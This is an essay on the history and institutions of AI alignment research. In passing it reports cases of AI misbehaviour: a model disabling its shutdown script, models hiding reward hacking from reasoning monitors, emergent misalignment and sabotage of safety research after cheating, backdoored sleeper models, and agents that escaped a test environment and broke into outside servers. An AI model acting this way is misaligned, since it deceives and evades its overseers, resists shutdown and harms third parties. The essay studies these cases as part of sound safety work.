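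Interpretability tools were not always necessary. DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the team told it to put shutdown first, it always complied.

The most controversial part of the new approach was its limit on exploration. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is promising, and advises researchers who follow their curiosity to set a deadline for finding a proxy task. Ngo objected that people who make the most important discoveries rarely have a plan for using them, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how theirs would be used. Rohin Shah, also of DeepMind, answered that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The essay says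 that some of the field should do curiosity-driven research, but suggests that there is already too much because researchers enjoy it.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. A developer who knows why a method works is also more likely to know when it will fail on a new kind of AI. He thought progress was measurable too. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how a model completes a simple kind of sentence. His team could explain behavior of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in small models it had trained to be simple, so the comparison is not quite fair. One critic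 replied that a large network contains too much detail for anyone to understand completely.

DeepMind's judgement of sparse autoencoders looks right so far. In an artificial test with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four leading designs captured about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. DeepMind also kept the tool for exploring unexpected behavior, a use recommended in *Position* (2025), a paper defending sparse autoencoders.

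There is much less evidence for the two-week limit. Simple methods worked in these examples partly because earlier research had already shown that networks represent many concepts as directions. If everyone in the field followed DeepMind's rule, the field might run out of such findings. So it matters that OpenAI and Anthropic have continued some more ambitious work. This supports having several hybrids with different research plans, or institutes that can continue this work when the hybrids lose interest.

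### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, when all three were at OpenAI. In a debate, two AI systems defend different answers to a question before a human judge. The hope is that the judge can follow the argument even when the question is too hard for a person to answer alone.

The idea for debate between AI systems came from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. Checking every line of play to find out whether White can force a win from a certain chess position would take too long, but the result of one game played from that position by two perfect players gives the answer. Similarly, in a debate, one system makes a claim and the other attacks its weakest step, until the judge has to check only one small point.

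*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) recounts the formal result behind this. If the number of rounds can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, such as its square or cube, a judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge with limited time and no debaters could settle only a class that most researchers believe is much smaller.

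The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. Experiments with human debaters soon showed that a dishonest debater could make an argument so long and tangled that the opponent knew it was wrong but could not find the faulty step. Irving moved to DeepMind, where he and two colleagues proved in 2023 that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win without doing vastly more computation than the original problem requires. He later joined the British government's AI Security Institute and worked with the same colleagues on a new form of debate intended to prevent tangled arguments.

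Experiments have given reasonable support to the basic idea behind debate. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* later compared four games and found that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system it supervised. But success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger, and debate is meant for supervising stronger systems.

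Researchers have only recently begun to test debate in training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines whether a weak AI judge can use debates to give a stronger model better rewards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate made models less likely to earn high scores by exploiting weaknesses in an AI judge. It left "fuzzy" tasks, which cannot be checked automatically, to future work, though scalable oversight would be most valuable for them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* adds that the original theorem concerns which answers a judge can verify, but developers also need to know whether a model can learn to produce them.

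As of late 2026, no company was known to have trained a released model mainly through debate. The delay counts against the view that theory spreads easily inside hybrids, because debate began at the same company as InstructGPT, with some of the same people, and its theorists spent years in AI companies. RLHF went from the 2017 experiments to a product in less than five years, while debate was still experimental after eight. This is probably because companies have had cheaper ways to judge most of the answers their customers want. If so, they may need debate only when models do work that people and automatic tests can no longer check, and nobody will know until then whether the theory was useful.

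### Agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, worked furthest from deployed systems. By 2014 it had a program of mathematical problems about very capable agents. These included the puzzle of the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills, how to design an agent that would not resist correction (a property called corrigibility), and how to reason about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

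The third problem led to the institute's main result, logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. In standard probability theory, a reasoner who accepts the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of everything that follows from them. No real reasoner can do this, because working out the consequences takes time. Someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of pi may reasonably think there is a 10 percent chance that it is a seven, even though the axioms already determine the digit.

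Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if someone eventually proves the statement, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 percent. The traders are computer programs that run in a reasonable amount of time. A logical inductor sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

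Suppose the market kept charging 30 cents for shares in "this digit is a seven" for one distant digit of pi after another. A simple program could sell a share each time and pay out a dollar on about a tenth of them, making an average profit of 20 cents. A logical inductor cannot allow such profits forever, so its prices must move towards 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that its probabilities have many other desirable properties, such as settling down over time and being consistent, in a certain sense, with its later probabilities being reliable. They also gave an algorithm for computing these probabilities, but it is far too slow for practical use.

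Logical induction made real progress on an old philosophical problem, but it did not solve the puzzle of the two bills or show how to align an AI. No AI company is known to have used it to train a model. In 2021, Rob Bensinger said the institute's researchers still considered the mathematics useful but had become less confident that they could finish it before advanced AI arrived. By the end of 2020, the institute had also judged its experimental work on new foundations for optimization largely unsuccessful. In 2024, it made policy and public communication its priorities and stopped supporting its agent foundations team, because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

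Defenders point to the institute's influence on how other researchers think. Corrigibility became a standard term. A 2019 paper by researchers from the institute and elsewhere described how a model could behave well during training to pursue a different goal later. One of them, Evan Hubinger, moved to Anthropic and led a 2024 experiment in which researchers gave language models hidden bad behavior and found that safety training often failed to remove it. Ngo admired the institute for its ideal of fundamental scientific progress, which he thinks younger alignment researchers have mostly lost. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings helped persuade them to enter the field.

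Those are substantial achievements, but they come mostly from essays and concepts, and others might have reached the same concepts without the mathematics. The logical induction theorem is only ten years old, and undirected research in the TRACES study often took 20 to 30 years to contribute to an innovation, so it is too early to call the theorem useless. Still, the independent institute gave its researchers unusual freedom but has not found a way for AI companies to use their mathematics.

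### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, a team led by Jan Betley and Owain Evans of Truthful AI reported a result it had not expected. The team used OpenAI's service for customizing models to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code, saying for instance that AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. The model had apparently learned something about the assistant's character as well as a coding habit.

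Companies routinely sell model customization, so the discovery raised an urgent practical problem as well as a basic question about why training on one task changes behavior on others. OpenAI published an explanation in June. Using sparse autoencoders, its researchers found a feature that was active on text by morally dubious characters and became stronger in the misaligned models. Strengthening this feature made a normal model misbehave, and training on a few hundred examples of good behavior was enough to restore a misaligned one. That month, outside researchers reproduced the effect in open models with as few as half a billion parameters, so studying it required much less computing power.

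In November Anthropic found the same pattern in a setting close to its real training. A model that learned to cheat on programming tests also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. The best remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that exercise, so it would not learn to associate cheating with being a bad assistant. Nine months after the original discovery, Anthropic said it had begun using this technique to train its own models.

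The explanation of emergent misalignment is still incomplete. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards. Repairs can also be partial. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 41 percent. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty raised its score on an honesty test above its original level, but 21 to 24 percent of its answers were still misaligned.

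Companies explained the effect quickly because they already had models, interpretability tools and training systems. But they also had these when Truthful AI, a small nonprofit, found the effect first, needing only a paid service and some open models. This access let it do work that the hybrids had missed. Because Truthful AI published its results, the hybrids were able to use them within months.

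### Comparing the five histories

| Line of work | Origin | Time to practical use | What carried it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | University research from about 2011, extended by OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017 | About ten years from the university work, under five from the 2017 paper | Papers, then people changing companies | In wide use, alongside AI feedback and automatic checks |
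| Sparse dictionaries | Neuroscience in the mid-1990s | About 30 years, but under three from the 2023 work on language models | Papers, code and released autoencoders | One of several tools for audits, with disputed value |
| Debate | OpenAI in 2018, from complexity theory | Not yet in known use after eight years | A few theorists who moved between institutions | Experiments in training |
| Agent foundations | An independent institute, with its main theorem in 2016 | No known use of the theorem after ten years | Essays, concepts and former staff | Very few researchers |
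| Emergent misalignment | A nonprofit's experiment on a commercial model in 2025 | Nine months to a remedy in training | Papers, open models and a commercial service | Partly explained and partly preventable |

Like other tracing studies, these five chosen cases cannot show how often hybrids or separate institutes succeed. The lines of research also differ in difficulty. A training method that improves a chatbot would probably have spread faster than a theory of agents, wherever each originated.

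The case for hybrids would be weaker if companies adopted methods from outside institutes as often and as quickly as comparable methods from their own staff. It would also be weaker if outsiders regularly discovered important faults in models that company researchers could have examined first, as happened with emergent misalignment, or if companies repeatedly abandoned basic research that someone else later made useful. Sparse dictionaries could become an example of this last pattern if an outside group fixes their faults. To test these claims fairly, someone would have to list the methods that both kinds of institution proposed in a given year, before knowing which had succeeded, and then follow all of them.

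## The record of alignment teams inside AI companies

AI companies have much of what made Bell Labs work. Their models keep producing new problems, and the engineers who can change the models work nearby. Bell's researchers also had funding that no product manager could take away, which alignment teams have found much harder to get.

### Where the teams sit

Anthropic's alignment team does both research and production work. It develops methods and data for training Claude, helps shape Claude's character, and tests models for unexpected behavior. In late 2026 its featured publications included a theory of why AI assistants behave like people and an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered other organizations' computer systems without permission. A separate team works on interpretability.

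Google DeepMind has separated long-term work from current work more clearly. In a 2024 summary, its AGI Safety and Alignment team described itself as the company's main group for technical work on extreme risks from AI. The team was part of a larger organization led by Anca Dragan, in which another team handled safety training for current Gemini models. Kelly's Bell Labs similarly had a separate research unit.

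OpenAI has reorganized its alignment work repeatedly. It put long-term research into one team in 2023 and spread the members across the company in 2024. By 2026 its alignment researchers had their own blog and were doing some studies with outside groups such as Apollo Research.

These arrangements put alignment researchers close to the people who build the models, but that doesn't determine who gets the chips when a product launch and a slow experiment need them in the same week.

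### What insiders can see

A mistake at Google illustrates what people learn by running the training themselves. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn a high score without doing the task, as when a coding assistant edits its tests.

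Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports measurements from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a similar run without the penalty on the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, so the penalty was probably the cause.

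If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have seen an improvement, because the shortcuts mentioned there fell from 89 to 80.

Researchers already knew of the danger, because in 2025 OpenAI had deliberately penalized a model's reasoning and found that the model learned to hide its intentions. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found something similar with open models. It repeated Anthropic's experiment on models that learn to cheat on programming tests, but added a common penalty that keeps a model from drifting too far from its original behavior. The model still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning described an honest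 attempt at the problem. So outsiders could have discovered the general effect, but they could hardly have learned that Google had made this mistake or measured its consequences.

The same reproduction shows how lack of access limits outsiders. Its models cheated consistently, but the cheating led to other bad behavior much less reliably than in Anthropic's experiment. This may be because the open models were too different from Claude, or because of something in Anthropic's programming exercises. Testing these explanations properly would require both sets of models and exercises, but outsiders don't have Anthropic's.

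Insiders can also track a behavior during training, before the model is finished. OpenAI has studied "metagaming", in which a model reasons beyond the task's scenario about how someone might be grading or watching it. Metagaming is harmless by itself, but a model would need it to evade a monitor. OpenAI's researchers recommend studying it throughout training because a model may later stop expressing this reasoning in readable text. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the metagaming research as joint work with OpenAI, so a nonprofit can share this kind of access without joining the company.

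Alignment teams inside companies can also get results into a release decision quickly, while a university group would usually have to wait until the model was on sale to test it. In 2025 Anthropic included a detailed alignment assessment for the first time in a system card, its report on a model's testing. It drew on all the tests in that card when it decided to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than Claude Sonnet 4. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon also has an alignment assessment, with a part on cheating and overreach.

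However, Transformer reports that access varies within the companies and that some employees say they have little more access than academics do.

### Superalignment and its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to give the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much more capable than people. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to help align stronger systems.

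The team's best-known experiment, published that December as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model to supervise a large one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The team trained GPT-4 on often-wrong answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. If GPT-4 had only learned to copy the smaller model's mistakes, it would have done no better than that model. With a training method that encouraged it to disagree with the smaller model when it was confident, GPT-4 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This was use-inspired basic research, and few groups outside OpenAI could have done it because it required training GPT-4.

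Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and never gave it close to the promised share of computing power. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research.

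John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over alignment research and left for Anthropic that August. He said he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to investing in alignment. His account is hard to reconcile with Leike's, although the two men led the work only months apart. Neither was a neutral witness, since Leike was resigning in protest and Schulman was parting on good terms. OpenAI did not publish usage figures that could have shown which account was right.

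The pledge would have been a poor substitute for Bell's levy even if OpenAI had kept it. It covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so if the company's supply grew tenfold over the four years, the team's share would fall to 2 percent. Bell's levy was binding and grew with the telephone business, whereas an alignment team had only its employer's promise, which Aghion and colleagues would not have expected researchers to trust.

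OpenAI continued to reorganize, breaking up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. That team had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team formed in 2024 to promote the company's mission to staff and the public. Neither team did long-term technical research like Superalignment's, so their closures are weak evidence about OpenAI's support for such research.

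Some of Superalignment's work continued after the team broke up. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to lead research on similar problems. In June 2024 OpenAI published the team's work on finding features inside GPT-4 with sparse autoencoders. OpenAI lost people and time, but much of what those people knew stayed in the field.

### What researchers may publish

From around 2022, DeepMind and OpenAI became stricter about what their staff could publish, as they began selling more products. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that papers and blog posts had to pass an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look. The employee, who asked for anonymity, said people were reluctant to spend time on a project if they expected the company to block publication.

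Review can therefore influence what researchers work on even when they are formally free to choose, because a sensitive topic may bring them no paper and no credit. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. If that is right, the review discourages the work on worst cases that Ngo considers characteristic of alignment research.

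The biologists Stern studied accepted lower pay in exchange for the right to publish. AI companies pay so well that researchers may agree to give up some of that right. When they do, the public loses the unpublished results, even if the researchers feel fairly compensated.

This testimony comes from very few people and is mostly about one company. Hilton, who spoke under his own name, thought that staying insulated from commercial pressure would probably be different now, but he left in 2023, so he can describe the earlier freedom better than its loss. The companies also still publish some embarrassing results, including Google's mistake with the penalty.

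Companies can delay even promised disclosures when a product is ready. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google committed to publishing information about its models' capabilities, limitations and risks. Fortune (2025) reported that Google then released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the model card that should have contained this information. A spokesperson said the model had been tested before release. Google published its report weeks after the launch, too late to inform the decisions of people who had already started using the model.

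### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute in October 2026 concerned what safety staff could share outside the company. It followed an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

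On October 1, news organizations reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

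The three researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR but gave no details, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI. In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

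Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI did not say which information it accused the researchers of mishandling, and the letter is their own defense. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break an information rule while doing useful safety work.

The case still shows a problem for hybrids, because Korbak's and Balesni's jobs involved dealing with outsiders. If safety staff cannot tell which conversations could get them fired, they will probably say less to everyone outside the company, including assessors it has invited. Bell's researchers and engineers could share almost anything with each other because they worked for the same owner. Alignment researchers also need to share knowledge with competitors, nonprofits and governments, and a company has legitimate secrets to protect from all of them.

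### Assessors inside the companies

In the past, outside groups tested most models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company's own use of an unreleased model can also be dangerous, and the danger depends on the company's monitoring and rules as well as on the model. Apollo therefore wanted outsiders to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

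In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to allow versions of this. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four groups with narrower tasks.

| Assessor | Company | Task | Control over publication |
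|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Independent review with employee-like access | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misaligned behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models try to undermine oversight and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |
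| Transluce | OpenAI | Judge the quality of the company's alignment tests | OpenAI can redact nonpublic information, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Use interpretability to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of that pledge. NPR reported that many safety researchers agreed (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

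The terms of access support the criticism. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff have six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, the models' raw written reasoning, records of earlier tests and OpenAI's safety case documents. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Apollo has a team of six for four months. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, had recommended continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

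Transluce also negotiated some protection. It takes no payment from OpenAI, although the company covers the cost of computing. It can tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. The committee has authority over the company and can see a finding even if the public cannot, but the protection depends on the committee acting on what it reads.

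*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. This delay is sensible for a security hole that an attacker could use. It is less justified when assessors find that a training method encourages deception, because other companies may be using the same method.

### Whether the knowledge gets out

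Embedded assessors could contribute to research as well as check whether a company follows its own rules. Apollo plans to publish one report on what training encourages models to do and another on testing, internal use and detection. If Apollo can identify which training conditions lead a model to undermine oversight, other companies can use the finding and theorists can try to explain it. METR can set its own priorities within the training run OpenAI has chosen for it, so it has some of a researcher's freedom.

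The publication rules will keep the newest knowledge out of the public reports. Transluce may study at least one internal-only model, but it cannot publish what it learns from it. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Much of what assessors learn through personal contact will therefore go unpublished, though it may help them choose better experiments when they return to their own organizations.

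Goodfire's arrangement mostly moves knowledge the other way, from Goodfire to OpenAI. Its interpretability researchers will help OpenAI's staff find and fix problems during training, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work. Such contracts can be useful, as Fraunhofer's clients seem to find, but in that role Goodfire is more a supplier to OpenAI than a check on it.

Most of these agreements are therefore more like audits than joint laboratories. An outside theorist with a new idea about how goals form during training still has no regular way to test it on a frontier model. A company could reserve some places for such people, under the same security rules, and let them pursue their own questions.

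### How well the companies have done

Alignment teams inside AI companies have their best record on technology transfer. Anthropic adopted a remedy for cheating within months of the first paper on emergent misalignment, a speed that is hard to match outside a company. The evidence is largely published methods and test results, which other researchers can examine. But the companies write these documents themselves, and an alignment assessment in a release report does not prove that the assessment changed the release.

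The published work shows that company teams can answer questions that outsiders cannot, but not that they produce more research for the same money. Companies do not publish what each project cost or which papers they withheld, and Truthful AI, an outside group, found emergent misalignment with far fewer resources than company teams have.

The evidence on problem selection is mostly testimony. Former employees with a grievance have more reason to speak than contented ones, and current employees have reasons to keep quiet. There is less documentary evidence, but it fits the complaints. Superalignment's dissolution is documented. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, pointed out that Anthropic's public safety roadmap, which is meant to set out some of its highest-priority goals, had no goal for alignment. Anthropic's alignment team publishes a great deal, so the omission does not mean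 that the company neglects the subject, but it leaves outsiders without a commitment to hold the company to.

AI companies thus work as hybrids for problems that appear in their current models. They protect slow research, or research that could embarrass them, much less than Bell Labs did before 1984, though judging how much less depends on testimony that nobody has been able to check. Assessors with access to records of computing use could check some of this testimony by reporting how much computing alignment teams had requested and received, without revealing anything about the models. None of the tasks that OpenAI announced for its four assessors includes this check.

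## The record of universities, nonprofits and public funders

Researchers who want to study something slow, or something that would embarrass an AI company, can go to a university, join a nonprofit or apply for public money. They gain freedom, but most lose daily contact with frontier models, and many depend on a few funders.

### Universities

A professor can choose a problem without asking whether it will improve a product, and can publish the answer without a communications department's approval. This arrangement works better for a mathematician who studies agents and needs little equipment than for an experimenter. Transformer reported in 2025 that training a frontier model took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Less than a decade earlier, a university could have trained a leading language model on a handful of chips. David Krueger, a professor at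 the University of Montreal, said many researchers feel they have to join a company if they want to work on the best models.

Academic publication is also slow for AI research, where a new model may appear before reviewers finish reviewing a paper about the last one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Academics avoid much of this delay by posting papers online before review. Review quality may be a bigger problem, since reviewers are unpaid. So many overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do the work that ICML, a major machine learning conference, added a statement condemning the practice.

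Academic freedom also belongs mainly to professors. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about research that collects data from people. One doctoral student, whose adviser wanted to improve benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in" more important questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another student's mentors opposed any work with human subjects. In the terms of Aghion and colleagues' model, these students had accepted low pay without getting creative control in return.

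Lack of resources seems to hold back research on people more than academic rewards do. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time at 2.6 and lack of funding at 2.3 as barriers to studying people, but effects on their careers and publications at only about 1. One interviewee said a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another could not run a $300,000 study after losing a grant. This difference in cost probably helps to explain why Silva and Oduro found that only about 1 percent of the safety papers they counted study people.

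Ethics boards give universities one clear advantage in studies with people. Interviewees said the lack of formal ethics review at nonprofits and companies hindered such studies. One nonprofit manager dealt with this by paying for student fellowships at universities. That is a sensible division of labor, though it hardly applies to research on theorems or network activations. About 71 percent of the survey's respondents were academics, and Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, so the results are more informative about working in universities than about how universities compare with other employers.

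### Nonprofits and their funders

Nonprofits such as Apollo Research and METR have no product to protect and can move faster than a university department. But federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment, so most of these groups rely on donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among the greatest risks to humanity. The best known of these donors is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported that the donor had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to organizations and individuals preparing for very powerful AI.

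Many researchers, grantmakers and company employees also live in the same few cities and know each other socially. A researcher hiring for a new team told Transformer that taking someone he already knew was much easier, because he had to vet strangers. Hiring this way saves time, but a group of friends may leave a mistaken idea unchallenged. When Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish at mainstream conferences, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Some academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering old methods.

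These complaints come partly from people in rival fields, and nobody has measured how much work the insularity has wasted. The concentration of funding is better documented. Isenson's conclusion from weapons research, that every field needs several independent funders, applies at least as strongly to alignment research.

Most alignment nonprofits are also small. *There should be more AI safety orgs* argued that existing groups could not grow fast enough to absorb the available talent, so more people should start new ones. The founder of a new organization wrote it and admitted to being biased. In 2026 a group of theorists took nearly the opposite view and founded one large organization for many kinds of research.

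### Resolution

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team joined with Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies mathematics to neural networks, to launch Sequent in mid-2026. They renamed it Resolution two weeks later because a former colleague had just founded a company called Sequent (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of the alignment method called debate, leads the organization. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. The founders planned to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, then perhaps ten times as much later. Clark (2026) described the plan in *Import AI 461* as a portfolio of "under-resourced research bets".

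Resolution aims to have good reasons to expect that a superhuman AI will be safe before anyone trains one. Its founders think AI companies mostly react to faults as they find them. A company can test a model in situations it controls, but it cannot safely test what a very capable system would do with months of unsupervised work in the world. To predict that, researchers would need a much better scientific understanding of how training shapes a model.

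They might also use an asymptotic guarantee, a theorem showing that the chance of unsafe behavior falls to a tolerable level if developers use enough data and training time. Mathematicians have proved such guarantees for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not expect to do so either. It plans to make simplifying assumptions about training, prove guarantees that hold under them, and then help developers bring real training closer to the assumptions. The founders do not consider any single approach highly likely to work, so they want to try several.

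Timaeus brought one of these approaches, singular learning theory, which it combines with the study of how structure forms in a network during training, according to *Announcing Timaeus*. Standard statistical theory assumes that one setting of a model's parameters fits best and that any change to it worsens the fit, so complexity can be measured by counting parameters. In a neural network, many settings give the same behavior, so the count overstates the complexity. Watanabe's theory replaces the count with λ, which is small when a wide range of settings works almost equally well. In Bayesian learning, the solution with the lowest score, *nL* + λ log *n*, is favored, where *n* is the number of examples and *L* is the error. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.11 and a λ of 2, while a complex one has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 10. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution is favored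 because it scores 124 and the complex one scores 169. With 10,000, the simple solution scores 1,118 and the complex one scores 1,092, so the complex one is favored. The switch happens at about 7,100 examples.

If the two solutions were an honest strategy and a dishonest one, a developer would want to know when the change was coming. Timaeus estimates λ in real networks to look for such changes. But the predictions assume Bayesian learning, and developers train networks through millions of small updates, so researchers have to test experimentally whether the predictions carry over. UK AISI, which lists training dynamics among its research problems, notes that nobody has a concise theory connecting those updates to what the network becomes.

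### Why one organization, and why outside the companies

Resolution's founders believe that no theoretical nonprofit has yet changed how developers train frontier models, which fits the history of logical induction. They think small groups lack the engineers and money to do so, and that related ideas are spread across separate organizations.

Debate illustrates the second problem. A theorist can prove that two perfect debaters would end up telling the truth, but the proof is useless if ordinary training never produces such debaters. Learning theory might show which strategies training can reach. It might also identify when in training a small intervention would have the most effect, but not which behavior to encourage, and debate could help researchers judge that. Researchers in separate organizations might exchange ideas like these every six months, which would allow only six exchanges if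 superhuman AI were three years away.

A large organization can also afford better security, which companies may require before they share unreleased models. To avoid the usual drawbacks of size, Resolution has a federated design in which a few research directors each control the direction, culture and hiring of one area and report to Irving. The founders hope this will preserve the focus and strong opinions of a small team.

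The founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them access to models and a view of how developers train them. They stayed outside partly because their research may find only obstacles, and it is easier to raise an alarm from outside. They also think safety research in companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all experimental, because urgent problems with current models draw researchers' attention. Vannevar Bush similarly worried that applied work drives out basic research. The founders expect to be drawn toward urgent problems too.

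Resolution is therefore a hybrid, with theorists and engineers under one mission, but an incomplete one because it has no system of its own in which to use its discoveries, as Bell Labs had in AT&T's telephone network. Its budget covers small and medium-sized experiments but no large training runs, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. It will have to persuade a company to use what it discovers. The theorists who work on debate have not yet managed that despite spending years inside AI companies, so a new organization should not expect it to be easy, even with good ideas.

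### Fast growth and its costs

Coefficient Giving confirmed a grant of up to $160 million to Resolution six weeks after the first conversation. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that within its first couple of months Resolution had merged with Timaeus, found offices and grown to almost 30 people.

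For now, Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder. The full grant equals nearly four-fifths of the $205 million that Transformer had counted from the same donor for the whole field over roughly two years. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding Resolution, every team there would lose its money at once. The NIH laboratories with several grants kept their staff when one lapsed, but Resolution lacks that protection until it finds other donors.

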